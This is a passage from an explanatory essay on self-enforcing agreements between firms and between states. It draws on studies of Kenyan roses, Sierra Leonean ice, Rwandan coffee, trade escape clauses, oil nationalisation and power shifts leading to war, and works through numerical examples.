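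Growers in the affected regions put their regular buyers first, even though auction prices were higher than most of these buyers had agreed to pay. Relative to growers elsewhere, their deliveries to regular buyers fell by about 17%, while their auction sales fell by about half. After adjusting for other differences between the firms, Macchiavello and Morjaria found that the share of workers lost was 40 percentage points higher at growers who sold only at auction than at those who sold only to regular buyers. This suggests that growers with relationships to protect tried harder to keep their workers. But the comparison covers only 42 firms, and without the adjustments the gap was 17 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance.

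A grower's effort also depended on how long it had known the buyer. Deliveries held up best in relationships with about 500 past shipments, and less well in both newer and older ones. About a quarter of the relationships in the affected regions were past that point. According to the paper's fitted curve, a relationship at the peak delivered half a normal week's volume more than a brand-new one.

The paper's explanation is that buyers do not know at first which growers are reliable and become more confident with each successful delivery. A new relationship is not yet worth enough to justify an expensive effort. After a few years it is worth more, but the buyer still has doubts and might leave if the roses don't arrive. Once the grower has made hundreds of deliveries, the buyer will blame a missed shipment on the violence, so the grower can miss one with little risk of losing the buyer.

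Ordinary trade before the violence supports part of this explanation. When the number of past shipments doubled, the minimum value of a relationship rose by about half. In the simplest models, including MacLeod and Malcomson's, the best agreement can stay the same indefinitely, so a relationship would not become more valuable just by lasting. Something must therefore build up over time. This could plausibly be confidence in the other side, but partners may also become more useful to each other as they learn to work together.

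The evidence for the later decline is thinner because only a minority of the 94 relationships in the affected regions were old enough to show it. But growers in the peaceful regions showed no such pattern, so the decline is unlikely to be something that happens in old relationships generally.

Buyers did not offer more money to get their roses during the violence. The paper's explanation is that the relationships were already supporting the largest promises they could, so growers could not have trusted an offer of more, just as A could not trust B to cede more than 1 a period.

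Most of the relationships survived. By the next season, 17% of those in the affected regions had ended, compared with about 8% elsewhere. In the affected regions, relationships were more likely to continue if the grower had delivered more.

### When new competitors arrive

A new competitor can permanently improve a partner's alternatives, unlike a temporary price rise or a few weeks of violence. *Relationships on the Rocks* (Ghani and Reed, 2022) studies a case of this in the market for ice in Sierra Leone. Fishing boats need ice to keep their catch fresh on trips far from shore. At the start of 2013, a single manufacturer supplied all the ice at three wharves near the capital, Freetown. It sold through five independent retailers and set the price, so the retailers could not compete by charging less. The study covers their sales to about 150 fishing firms over 18 months.

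The manufacturer's machines and trucks often broke down, and the manufacturer gave priority to restaurants and bars, which paid about twice as much. About 18% of the fishermen's ice orders arrived late, and a boat whose order was late could lose a day at sea while the owner still had to feed the crew. A truck could carry only about six average orders, and the retailer decided who got the ice that arrived first.

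Retailers used this power to reward loyalty. When asked which customers would wait for them even if ice were available sooner elsewhere, the retailers named 73% of their customers. On days when the manufacturer sold unusually large amounts to other customers, the chance of a late order rose by about 9 percentage points for fishermen not considered loyal and by about 6 for those who were. In return for this partial protection against shortages, loyal fishermen gave the retailers steady business.

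Four new manufacturers then entered the market and more than doubled its capacity. Two used savings from selling water and ice cubes, and two bought machines on credit from an importer. Their financing had little to do with the relationships on the wharves, so it is easier to treat their entry as the cause of what followed. The share of late orders fell from 21.7% in the first half of 2013 to 1.4% in the first half of 2014, and the price of ice fell by about 8%.

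Once ice arrived on time, being first in line was worth very little. Fishermen became 9 percentage points more likely to switch retailers from one order to the next. Almost all of the increase came at Goderich, the only wharf that had more than one retailer from the start, where 80% of fishermen switched at some point. The increase there was smaller among fishermen whom retailers had called loyal (9 points) than among the others (about 15 points), although this difference is only weakly significant.

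In terms of the earlier model, the shock reduced the surplus both by making ice easier to get elsewhere and by making the old agreement worth less to fishermen. Ramey and Watson's work implies that such a relationship will end however the two sides divide the remaining surplus. But the retailers created more surplus by increasingly letting fishermen pay for some of their ice after selling the catch, without interest. This credit went mainly to the fishermen they had previously considered loyal, and it grew most at Goderich. After the first wave of switching, relationships became more stable again.

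So the old agreement lapsed, but the trust behind it was still useful. A retailer who gives credit has to know who will pay, and the original retailers knew this from experience. Three new retailers tried to enter the market, but none lasted six months. By the end, the original five retailers still made 87% to 96% of sales at each wharf, while the original manufacturer's share had fallen to 58% at one wharf and 65% at another.

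The study measures loyalty by the retailer's opinion, which was collected after the first new manufacturer had started selling at one of the wharves. The finding that credit grew most where retailers competed also rests on comparing one wharf with two others, so something else about Goderich could explain it. The main sequence of events is clearer because the records follow the same retailers and fishermen before and after the shortage ended.

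Competition did more damage among coffee mills in Rwanda. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2021), in *The dangers of emerging-market competition*, describe their study of agreements between mills and the farmers who supply them. Under these agreements, which no court enforces, a mill may lend a farmer money or fertiliser before the harvest, the farmer may let the mill pay later for coffee, and the mill may help the farmer with unrelated expenses after the season. Macchiavello and Morjaria surveyed mill managers and farmers about these practices and combined the answers into an index.

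Mills with many competitors nearby may also differ from other mills in other ways, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The study instead used an engineering model of where mills could sensibly operate. It compared mills whose own areas were equally suitable but whose surroundings had more or fewer good sites for rivals. This works as long as good sites nearby affect a mill's dealings with farmers only by bringing in competitors, a reasonable assumption that nobody can fully check.

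Mills with more competitors had fewer informal agreements and performed worse. Farmers were also worse off, despite having more mills to choose from, and they supplied less coffee to mills in total. The paper gives two reasons. A farmer who has taken a loan from one mill can sell the crop to a nearby rival instead, and competition also cuts the mill's profits, which leaves less for the two sides to share. In the earlier model, this means the farmer's outside option rises and the joint payoff falls. The average mill already had six competitors, so the results describe the effect of adding one more to a crowded market. They do not show that farmers would be better off with a single buyer.

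Two differences help explain why competition renewed the agreements in Sierra Leone but eroded them in Rwanda. Ghani and Reed point out that an ice retailer waits only a few days for its money, while credit in the coffee trade lasts for a season. A farmer who has received a season's worth of help has much more to gain by cheating than a fisherman who owes for one load of ice. The new competitors also entered at different stages of the supply chain. In Freetown, they made ice, and most of the original retailers began buying from them, so the retailers gained alternatives along with the fishermen. In Rwanda, the new mills competed with the old ones for the same farmers' coffee.

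### Small stakes and many alternatives

Most of the firms in these studies could replace a partner without much trouble. A coffee mill could find another buyer at close to the market price, and a rose grower could sell at the auction, where most growers kept an account. The sums were also modest. The average coffee loan was $473,000, and a rose relationship was worth at least four weeks' revenue, so losing one would hurt the grower but probably not ruin it.

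Larger sums alone need not change the results, but having few alternatives could change them in either direction. Partners who can't replace each other lose more by separating, which should help keep them together. But it is also easier for one to demand better terms once the other depends on it. Markets with plenty of buyers and sellers offer little evidence about which effect would be stronger.

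None of these firms could use force against a partner, either. A buyer whose coffee went to someone else could not seize it, and lenders rarely accepted a mill's buildings or machinery as collateral, which are hard to repossess and resell in the countryside. The only violence in these studies came from outside the relationships, and it did not let a grower take anything from a buyer or keep a buyer from leaving. A partner that could do those things would gain more by cheating and have less to fear from being cut off.

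## Can contract terms or shared ownership widen the range?

Two firms that expect prices to change can prepare for this when they sign a contract. In Klein's account, written terms limit what a party can exploit and shift private enforcement capital to whichever party is more likely to be tempted to renege.

### Terms that limit or rebalance temptation

In the invented figures for Alcoa and Essex, each $1 of difference between the market price and the contract price was worth $1 million to one of the firms, and the agreement held from $8 below the contract price to $5 above it. If the contract fixed the price of only half the metal and left the rest at the market price, each $1 would be worth $500,000, and the agreement would hold from $16 below to $10 above. With a standard deviation of $4, the chance of a hold-up would fall from about 13% to less than 1%, provided the firms valued their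 relationship as much as before.

Klein illustrates the second use with an exclusive territory. A manufacturer relies on a distributor to promote its product, and the distributor could save money by skimping. If the manufacturer promises not to supply anyone else in the area, the distributor earns more from the relationship and would lose more if it were replaced. Suppose the distributor could gain $30,000 by skimping but has only $20,000 of capital, while the manufacturer could gain $35,000 by cheating and has $60,000. They have enough capital between them, but the distributor has too little and will cheat. An exclusive territory that moves $15,000 of capital from the manufacturer to the distributor leaves them with $45,000 and $35,000, so neither will cheat. The territory serves the same purpose as the bonus that B promised A, except that a court can enforce it.

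Shifting capital between the parties moves the range but doesn't widen it. If new terms moved $1.5 million of capital from Alcoa to Essex, the range would run from $6.50 below the contract price to $6.50 above it. It would still be $13 wide, but the chance of a hold-up would drop from about 13% to about 10% because the range would be centred on the most likely price.

Klein warns that contract terms that make small breaches less common can make the occasional breach much larger. The victim of a hold-up can limit its loss by walking away if there is no written contract, but a partner with a contract may be able to make it perform at a loss for years. If the contract in the example had ten years to run, a lasting gap of $1 would be worth up to $10 million to the firm that held its partner to the contract. An exclusive territory carries a similar risk. If demand outgrows what the distributor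 can handle, the manufacturer can't bring in a second one without paying off the first. On Klein's reading, General Motors had this problem after it promised to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher.

### Indexes and reopening clauses

Indexing the contract price to the market price keeps the gap between them small. If the contract price changes by 80% of any change in the market price, a $10 rise leaves a gap of $2. With the original amounts of capital, the market price could then fall by $40 or rise by $25 before either firm had reason to insist on the contract. This is why unexpected price rises led coffee mills to default on fixed-price contracts but not on indexed ones.

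An index works only while it tracks the right quantity. The index in the contract between Alcoa and Essex prevented small disputes until Alcoa's costs rose faster than the index, which led to a very large dispute.

The parties also need a number that both can check and neither can manipulate. A published coffee price qualifies, but a private offer to one partner usually doesn't, as Halac's work on hidden outside options suggests. Even a perfect index can only divide the value the agreement produces, so if A's share rose automatically with its outside option, the agreement would still fail once that option passed 8.

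The parties can agree to reopen the terms after a large change, as some treaties allow through escape clauses, rather than try to foresee every change. Suppose the contract resets its price to the market price whenever the two differ by $4. Neither Essex, with $5 million of capital, nor Alcoa, with $8 million, would ever gain enough from insisting on the old price to make a hold-up worthwhile.

The clause must also settle what happens if the parties can't agree. A duty to talk changes little, because when the gap is $6, Essex could attend every meeting and refuse every proposal. Naming an arbitrator or a fallback price means Essex can't stall this way. But it also gives each side a reason to argue about whether the trigger has been reached. And a firm that gives up its chance of a windfall will want something in return when it signs.

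### When better contracts weaken an agreement

Good formal contracts can make informal agreements harder to keep. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) restate their 1994 result that an employer and a worker can sustain an informal agreement about pay only if the formal contract they would otherwise use is sufficiently worse. If the formal contract is nearly as good, neither loses much when the informal agreement collapses.

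In the simple model in Gil and Zanarone's *On the Determinants and Consequences of Informal Contracting* (2015), the parties respond to a breach by either separating or writing the best formal contract they can, whichever earns them more. Cheaper or better formal contracts therefore increase what the parties earn after a breach, which leaves a party that cheats with less to lose.

The example of A and B shows how this might leave both worse off. They earn 20 a period under their informal agreement and 12 apart, and their combined gain from cheating is 24. Suppose they could also use a formal contract that brings in 18 a period before legal costs. If legal costs are 4 a period, the formal contract is worth 14. The informal agreement then earns 6 a period more, which is worth 24 today. That equals the gain from cheating, so the agreement just holds. If legal costs fall to 1, the formal contract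 is worth 17, and the informal agreement earns only 3 a period more, worth 12 today. That is less than the gain from cheating, so neither can trust the other. They use the formal contract instead, and the lower legal costs leave them earning 17 a period rather than 20.

Baker and colleagues found that an ordinary market can have the same effect. Even if a firm could manage a task better than the market does, its promises to its workers may not be credible when the market is a tolerable fallback. A small change in conditions can then force the firm to switch from employing workers to less efficient outsourcing.

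Formal terms can still help if they reduce the temptation to cheat by more than they raise the value of the fallback. An extra 1 a period after a breach is worth 4 to A and B today. A clause that cuts their combined gain from cheating by 8 therefore strengthens the agreement if it raises their fallback by 1 a period, but weakens it if it raises the fallback by 3, which is worth 12. Firms do combine formal contracts with informal agreements. Gil and Zanarone mention Lincoln Electric, which pays its workers by the piece under formal contracts and adds discretionary bonuses.

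The argument also assumes that the parties would sign a formal contract after a betrayal. If they would be too angry or suspicious to do so, the quality of that contract makes no difference. Gil and Zanarone found support for most of their model's predictions in the studies they reviewed, but they noted some predictions about how formal and informal contracts interact still lacked clear evidence.

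### Who owns the asset decides who is tempted

Ownership can also change what each side gains by cheating. Baker and colleagues study a supplier that uses an asset, such as a machine, to make a good for a buyer. The good always has some value elsewhere, though less than it has to the buyer. The parties can see both values, but a court can't verify either. Whoever owns the asset also owns the good.

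If the supplier owns the asset, a buyer that refuses to pay a promised bonus must still bargain for the good. In the model, the two settle on a price halfway between the good's value to the buyer and its value elsewhere. When the value elsewhere jumps, the supplier can get more by bargaining than the agreement promised, so it is tempted to break the agreement. The buyer is tempted to do so when that value drops, because the bargained price falls with it.

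If the buyer owns the asset, it can take the good, and the supplier can't sell the good to anyone else. The outside value no longer gives either of them a reason to break the agreement. But the buyer can also take the good without paying the bonus, so the supplier has to trust the buyer more.

Suppose good work makes the product worth 20 more to the buyer, and the best agreement pays the supplier a bonus of 20 for it. If the buyer owns the asset, it can gain 20 by not paying. If the supplier owns the asset, the buyer can gain only 10, because bargaining would give the supplier half of the extra value. But the supplier can then gain half of any rise in the outside value. The table adds up these temptations for outside values that vary by different amounts.

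| Difference between high and low outside value | Total temptation if the supplier owns the asset | Total temptation if the buyer owns the asset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |

If the future relationship is worth 25 to the buyer and supplier together, either form of ownership works as long as the outside value varies by no more than 30. If it varies more, only ownership by the buyer works. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is why firms buy their suppliers to secure their inputs. The practice had puzzled economists who expected markets to allocate supplies well enough. Ownership matters less to very patient parties, who can sustain the best agreement under either form.

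The result depends on how much of the value transfers with the asset. The Fisher brothers' threat to leave General Motors suggests that owning a machine doesn't help a buyer keep the people who know how to run it. The model also assumes that the buyer always values the good more than anyone else does. A shock that made the good more valuable to another buyer would give the buyer and seller a reason to end their relationship, regardless of who owned the machine.

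### Joint ownership

Economists who study single transactions tend to regard joint ownership as a poor arrangement because each owner needs the other's consent to use the asset, which gives both less reason to invest in it. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2002), in *Reputation And The Allocation Of Ownership*, showed that this weakness can help partners who deal with each other repeatedly. If cooperation breaks down, they are left with the worst possible arrangement, so both have more to lose by cheating.

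But joint ownership also raises the gain from cheating, so it helps only if it raises the value of the joint surplus by more. Suppose A owns a machine outright and A's outside option has risen to 8.5. The joint surplus is then worth 22 today, less than the 24 that A and B could gain by cheating. If they owned the machine jointly and neither could use it alone, A's outside option might fall back to 6, and the surplus would then be worth 32. The agreement would hold if joint ownership raised their combined gain from cheating to 30, but not if the gain rose to 36.

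In Halonen-Akatwijuka's model, joint ownership is best when investment is inelastic, meaning that the parties would invest almost as much for a smaller share of the return. It works less well if they can renegotiate ownership after a breakdown, because one party can then buy the other out and put the asset back to use. She found that joint ownership was still the best choice under a wide range of conditions.

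*Partnerships based on Joint Ownership* (Blonski and Herbold, 2024) gives an example in which her result fails. A man and a woman depend on one asset, and only he can invest. If he invests as agreed, they earn 17 a period after costs. He could instead spend 3 to make the asset more valuable to other partners, without raising what the pair produce. If he owned the asset, he would do this after the agreement broke down, to strengthen his bargaining position, and the pair would earn only 11. Under joint ownership, doing so would not be worth the cost to him, so he would invest nothing and they would earn 14.

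The pair would therefore lose 6 a period after a breakdown if he owned the asset, but only 3 if they owned it jointly. He could gain 2 by cheating in either case. He stays honest at a discount factor of 0.25 or more if he is the owner, but only at 0.4 or more under joint ownership. Joint ownership reduces the loss from a breakdown here, so he has less to lose by cheating.

Halonen-Akatwijuka assumes that the partners keep dealing with each other after a breach but stop cooperating. Blonski and Herbold think it more realistic that they separate. The man in their example would then earn 9 a period with the asset and another partner, so a breakdown would cost 8 a period under either form of ownership. But joint owners would first have to settle who gets the asset. If that costs 4 in lawyers' fees and wasted time, joint ownership adds a one-time loss of 4 to the cost of cheating. On this account,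 joint ownership deters cheating because it makes separation slow and expensive, so it adds little deterrence if the partners can divide their assets cheaply.

Some assets are hard to divide at any price. Blonski and Herbold mention an inherited house that the heirs can't agree to sell, and things that nobody can transfer by contract, such as a reputation or a shared secret. Consultants and lawyers often own their firm's name and client list jointly, while the partners in a joint venture may share the research results but keep their own buildings and machines. The paper also cites Brexit, where the number of issues to settle made separation very costly. The United Kingdom left anyway, so a costly exit does not always keep the parties together.

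All of this works only if someone can enforce the veto. If one owner can take or copy the asset, the other's right to refuse consent gives no protection. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis, in *Reputation and Ownership of Public Goods*, consider public goods that no owner can stop another from using. Common ownership can be best there too if investment is inelastic, again because it makes the punishment for cheating as severe as possible. But that result applies to partners who value the same public good, so it may not carry over to rivals who could each profit from using a shared invention alone.

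### Exchanging hostages

*Reputation and allocation of ownership* (Halonen 1995), an early version of Halonen-Akatwijuka's paper, noted that its model could also produce "a hostage type solution". The term goes back to rulers who handed over relatives to guarantee a treaty. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) applied the idea to business. It distinguishes credible commitments, which partners make through reciprocal acts that safeguard their relationship, from threats, which are one side's attempts to gain an advantage.

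Suppose A deposits something worth 4 with a bank and forfeits it the moment it cheats. If *k* is the value of this stake, A's condition becomes

*g* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*c* − *u*) + *k*

With the usual figures, the condition becomes 12 ≤ 4 × (10 − *u*) + 4, so A stays honest until its outside option exceeds 8 instead of 7. A stake of 4 offsets a rise of only 1 in the outside option because A loses the stake only once. If A forfeited the stake a period after cheating, the loss would be worth 3.2 today and the limit would be 7.8. The stake also raises the limit by less when A is more patient, by only 0.44 with a discount factor of 0.9.

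The stake must be something A loses beyond its future income from the agreement. Suppose A instead holds shares in the joint project that pay 1 a period, and that this dividend is part of the 10 it earns by cooperating. The future dividends are worth 4 today, but the condition already includes them in *c*, so adding 4 for the shares would count them twice and wrongly raise A's limit from 7 to 8. If A could cheat and keep collecting dividends, the limit would be only 6, so making the shares forfeitable still matters. A deposit counts as an additional stake only if A receives a return on it separately from the 10, or can expect to get it back if it behaves honestly.

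B's stake can also help keep A honest. Without stakes, concessions from B could raise A's limit only to 8. If A alone puts up 4, the limit with concessions is 9. If B also puts up 4, B can be trusted to accept as little as 8 a period. That leaves 12 for A, which is enough to keep it honest until its outside option reaches 10.

These gains disappear if B keeps whatever A forfeits. B could then cheat, accuse A of a breach and keep the stake, so its gain from cheating would rise from 12 to 16. B could no longer cede anything to A, and the limit would be 8, which a concession could achieve without a stake. MacLeod and Malcomson found the same problem with a worker's bond. A good hostage is therefore valuable to the party that gives it but useless to the party that holds it. Otherwise the parties need a neutral holder who can tell which of them cheated.

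If A loses its deposit only by cheating, the deposit doesn't stop A from leaving openly. When A's outside option is worth more than what B can offer, A can give notice, collect the deposit and go. A stake that A forfeits by leaving for any reason would discourage open exit too, but A would be reluctant to put it up.

### When a stake fails to deter

The printer and the jam maker from the opening example could use their shared laboratory as a stake. Suppose the printer has paid for a coating machine there and would lose its rights to the machine if it left to finish the waterproof carton alone. This deters the printer only if the jam maker can withhold the machine. If the machine is on the printer's own premises, the jam maker would need a court order or physical access to the building to take it away.

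The printer also must not be able to take the value with it when it leaves. If its chemists remember the formula and can build another machine for a quarter of the price, losing the first one costs only that quarter. The stake must still be worth something after the shock. If the printer wants to leave because it has found a coating that needs no machine, the discovery improves its outside option and makes its stake worthless at the same time. A state's share of the equipment in a joint AI project could lose its value in the same way.

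The table applies these cases to A's stake of 4, with A's share fixed at 10.

| What happens to the stake | What A expects to lose | Highest outside option at which A stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| A has no stake | 0 | 7 |
| A forfeits all of it | 4 | 8 |
| There is an even chance that nobody can withhold it | 2 | 7.5 |
| A can take three quarters of its value along | 1 | 7.25 |
| The shock makes it worthless to A | 0 | 7 |
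| The shock doubles its value to A | 8 | 9 |

If the shock makes the stake worthless, A's condition is again 12 ≤ 4 × (10 − *u*), and the limit returns to 7. A and B might have relied on the stake for years, since it would have protected them against any smaller improvement in A's outside option that left the stake's value intact. They would do better to choose a stake that the likely shock would make more valuable. For example, if they expect one of them to invent a better product, that party could pledge something it would need to sell the product, such as a licence or access to the other's customers.

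## What changes when the parties are states?

No court can make a powerful state keep its agreements, and states can also do things to a partner that firms can't. A government can seize a foreign company's oil wells on its own territory, and it can attack another state instead of just ending their dealings. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, even if they expect to meet every day for years, because the threat to end future dealings deters cheating only if the victim survives to carry it out.

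The ministers who sign an agreement may lose office before its benefits arrive, so they may care less about the distant future than a firm would. A new government may also face different pressure from voters and industries, which would change what it gains by cheating.

### Trade agreements and import surges

A large importing country can gain from a tariff at its partners' expense, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep some of their sales. If every country does this, they all end up worse off, so they agree to keep tariffs low. The more a country imports, the more it can gain by raising its tariff before the others respond.

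Bagwell and Staiger (1990), in *A Theory of Managed Trade*, model a self-enforcing trade agreement between countries whose trade volume swings widely. The countries keep tariffs low in normal times and raise them when trade surges. The higher tariffs reduce imports, which reduces the temptation to raise tariffs even further. Similarly, Rotemberg and Saloner's colluding firms cut their prices in a boom to reduce the temptation to undercut one another.

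Suppose a trade war would cost a country 20 in today's terms. The country could gain 10 by breaking the agreement in a normal year and 30 in a year when imports surge. If its partners insist on low tariffs in both kinds of year, it will cheat in the surge and start a trade war. If they let it impose a moderate tariff during the surge that cuts the remaining gain from cheating to 18, it has no reason to go further. Its partners lose some sales for a year but keep the agreement.

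Bown and Crowley (2009), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, found that American import policy from 1997 to 2006 fitted the theory. The published version, Bown and Crowley (2013), looks at tariffs on goods sold unfairly cheaply (antidumping duties) and tariffs that protect an industry from a surge in imports (safeguards). As predicted, new tariffs were more likely when imports had grown.

That result alone is weak evidence, because industries also lobby harder when imports surge, whether or not their government is trying to save an agreement. But the theory also predicts more new tariffs on goods whose buyers and sellers respond little to price, since foreign sellers then bear more of the cost, and fewer on goods whose imports are usually volatile. The data fitted both predictions, and lobbying alone would not obviously explain either.

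### Why an escape clause needs a price

Most trade agreements make this tolerance explicit through an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why governments want such clauses and why a country must give something up to use one.

In their model, two governments can't foresee how hard their own industries will press for protection. A price change, a new technology or a political realignment can suddenly make a tariff much more attractive. In each period, a government can keep its tariffs low, use the escape clause and pay a penalty, or cheat. Cheating ends cooperation for good, while a government that pays the penalty returns to the agreement in the next period with its reputation intact.

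Suppose two countries each earn 10 a year with low tariffs and would earn 6 in a trade war, and their discount factor is 0.8. Either could usually gain 12 by raising its tariffs. But in one year in ten, a struggling industry presses its government so hard that the gain is worth 30, and the tariff then costs the other country 20. If both countries have such a year at once, these gains and losses add up. Without an escape clause, the agreement would break down in such a year, because ending it costs a country only 4 a year from the next year on, which is worth 4 × 4 = 16 today.

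Now suppose the countries add an escape clause with a penalty of 14. In a normal year neither country uses it, because it would pay 14 to gain 12. Under heavy pressure a country gains 30, pays 14 and returns to the agreement. Each country then earns an average of 9.6 a year, so a country that left for good would lose 4 × 3.6 = 14.4. That is slightly more than the penalty, so it prefers to pay.

With a penalty below 12, both countries would use the clause every year and the agreement would achieve nothing. If the penalty were above about 14.3, a government under heavy pressure would rather cheat and leave than pay it. The range of workable penalties is wider if the other country receives the payment as compensation. Each country would then earn 11 a year on average and lose 20 by leaving, so the penalty could be as high as 20.

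A country pays the penalty because it wants to keep the agreement, so nobody has to collect it by force. An international body only has to check that the country has paid and tell the others. Rosendorff and Milner compare this with the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization. A country that uses GATT's main escape clause has to negotiate compensation with the exporting country or accept equivalent retaliation.

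A country that imposes an antidumping duty accuses the exporter of unfair trade and owes no compensation, so the theory predicts that countries will use these duties more often than the main escape clause. Countries used antidumping rules more than 2,000 times between 1970 and the paper's publication. The American law that implements the main escape clause produced 92 cases from 1975 to 1990, and only 13 of the industries involved received protection. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different countries and periods.

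An escape clause can also make an agreement easier to reach. If governments expect the first division of the gains to last for decades, they will bargain hard over it and may delay the agreement. They can bargain less hard if they know they can suspend a concession that turns out badly.

These benefits depend on the pressure being temporary. In the model, each period's shock is independent of the last one. If one country's gain from a tariff stayed at 30 forever, that country would use the clause every year. The other country would lose 20 a year, and even with 14 in compensation it would be better off without the agreement.

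Rosendorff and Milner mention that the Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no escape clause of this kind. One plausible reason is that a year of unrestricted arms building could leave a rival permanently weaker, even after the agreement resumed.

### Investing where the host can seize the project

A government can break a trade agreement by keeping foreign goods out, and it can also seize foreign investments that it hosts. Thomas and Worrall (1994), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, study a company that invests abroad knowing that international contracts are practically impossible to enforce. The host government could gain by seizing the project, but it would lose the benefits of future investment.

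The company can respond by starting small. Thomas and Worrall found that investment begins below the efficient level and rises over time, sometimes approaching it. Meanwhile, the company's expected future returns fall as the government's share grows. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in 1971 and called it the obsolescing bargain.

In an invented example, a company can build a project whose output is worth 100 a year and costs 60 a year, leaving 40 to share with the government. The government can seize a year's output, but then nobody will invest there again, so it will get nothing later. The government's discount factor is 0.8. If the company builds the whole project at once, it has to give the government 20 a year to prevent seizure, because those payments are worth 100 today, the same as the output the government could seize. That leaves the company 20 a year.

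The company does better by building half the project first and enlarging it only as fast as the government's future share becomes more valuable.

| Year | Output the government could seize | Left after costs | Government receives | Company receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 63 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| 3 | 78 | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| 4 | 98 | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| 5 onwards | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

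In year 1, the government's future income is worth 50, just enough to stop it from seizing the output. By year 5, that future income is worth 100, so the project can run at full size. The company's profits are worth 134 at the start, compared with 100 if it had built everything immediately. By year 5, its remaining profits are worth only 100.

A government that expects to lose office in year 3 would find this schedule unattractive, because all the income would go to its successor. Thomas and Worrall acknowledge this kind of problem in their 2010 paper. Later rewards are harder to rely on if the party that can't commit is less patient than its partner.

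### Oil windfalls and nationalisation

A sudden rise in the oil price can break such an arrangement. Suppose the price doubles for one year after the project has reached full size. The government could then seize output worth 200, while its future income from the project is worth 80. To prevent a seizure, the company would have to pay the government at least 120 that year. The company could afford this because it has 140 after costs, but its own future income is also worth only 80, so it would rather keep the 120 and leave.

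The two sides' futures are worth 160 together, less than the 200 at stake, so no tax rate can preserve the agreement. If the price doubled permanently, they would have 140 a year to share instead of 40. Their futures would be worth 560, and a suitable tax could preserve the agreement.

In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) tested a model of this general kind on nationalisations in the oil industry around the world from 1960 to 2006. In an earlier version, Guriev and colleagues explain that the government can't commit not to expropriate and the company can't commit to pay high taxes. Nationalisation wastes resources in the model, but governments still nationalise when the oil price is high.

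The data supported the model. Governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was high and when their political institutions were weak. According to the researchers' VoxEU summary, they controlled for the long-term trend in the price, so "high" means high relative to that trend. They measured institutions by how democratic a country was and how tightly its laws and other institutions constrained its leaders. They also compared each country with itself over time, and found that it was more likely to expropriate when its institutions were weaker.

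This study is probably the closest evidence on whether states leave agreements after a windfall. It covers many countries over nearly half a century, and a government can't easily manipulate the world oil price to justify nationalisation. But every country faces much the same price, so the study contains only a few separate booms. If something else encouraged nationalisation in the 1970s, such as newly independent states copying each other, comparing each country with itself over time wouldn't remove that influence.

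The result also concerns governments that had the oil on their territory. The foreign company could withdraw its staff and refuse to invest again, but it couldn't take the oil field with it. A state whose partners held the valuable assets would have less to gain by breaking the agreement.

### When power shifts too quickly

When two states can fight each other, an improvement in one state's position can also tempt its partner to break their agreement. War destroys lives and property, so some peaceful division of whatever they are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to agree on one. They may misjudge each other's strength or determination, but he shows that war is possible even when each understands the other perfectly.

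Suppose one state is growing stronger relative to a rival. Both want to avoid a war, so the rising state would like to promise fair treatment, and the declining state would accept that promise. But once the rising state is strong enough, it will have no reason to keep its promise. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this. Two states share a flow of benefits, and either can use force to lock in an expected share of everything to come, though fighting destroys part of it. *M*₁(*t*) is what state 1 could lock in at time *t*, and *M*₂(*t*) is what state 2 could lock in. *B* is the present value of all the benefits if nobody fights, and δ is the discount factor, *d* in the earlier examples. If state 1 is the one growing stronger, peace fails when

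δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side measures how much state 1's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is how much more the two states have in total at peace than they could get by force.

For example, suppose the benefits are 20 a year and δ is 0.8, so *B* is 100. A war would destroy 20% of the benefits forever and give the rest to the winner. State 1 has a 30% chance of winning today, so it could lock in 0.3 × 80 = 24, and state 2 could lock in 0.7 × 80 = 56. The bargaining surplus is 100 − 80 = 20. The table shows what happens if state 1's chance of winning rises next year and then stays at the new level.

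| State 1's chance of winning next year | *M*₁(*t* + 1) | Shift in power (left side) | Bargaining surplus (right side) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32 | 1.6 | 20 | Peace is possible |
| 60% | 48 | 14.4 | 20 | Peace is possible |
| 70% | 56 | 20.8 | 20 | State 2 attacks |
| 80% | 64 | 27.2 | 20 | State 2 attacks |

In the last row, state 1 would willingly make concessions to avoid war. It could give state 2 the whole 20 this year. But from next year state 1 will be able to lock in 64 by force, so it cannot credibly promise state 2 more than 36, which is worth 28.8 today. Its best credible offer is therefore worth 48.8, less than the 56 state 2 expects from attacking now.

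The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same rise from 30% to 80% took two years, reaching 55% after the first, state 1 could hand over the full 20 each year. Its offer would then be worth about 59, and state 2 would accept it.

### How this differs from breaking a business deal

Powell's condition resembles the pooled condition for a self-enforcing agreement, under which the parties' combined gains from cheating can't exceed the present value of their joint surplus. In both, the parties stay together only if separating would destroy enough. Both conditions also limit what a party can credibly concede. State 1 can't promise state 2 more than 36 from next year on, just as B couldn't promise A more than 1 a period.

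When the parties are states, though, a different party may break the agreement. A was tempted to cheat when it received a better outside offer. In Powell's case, the state whose prospects are improving wants to keep the peace, and the state that is losing ground attacks. A breakthrough by one member of an agreement may therefore tempt the others to act before that member can use its advantage.

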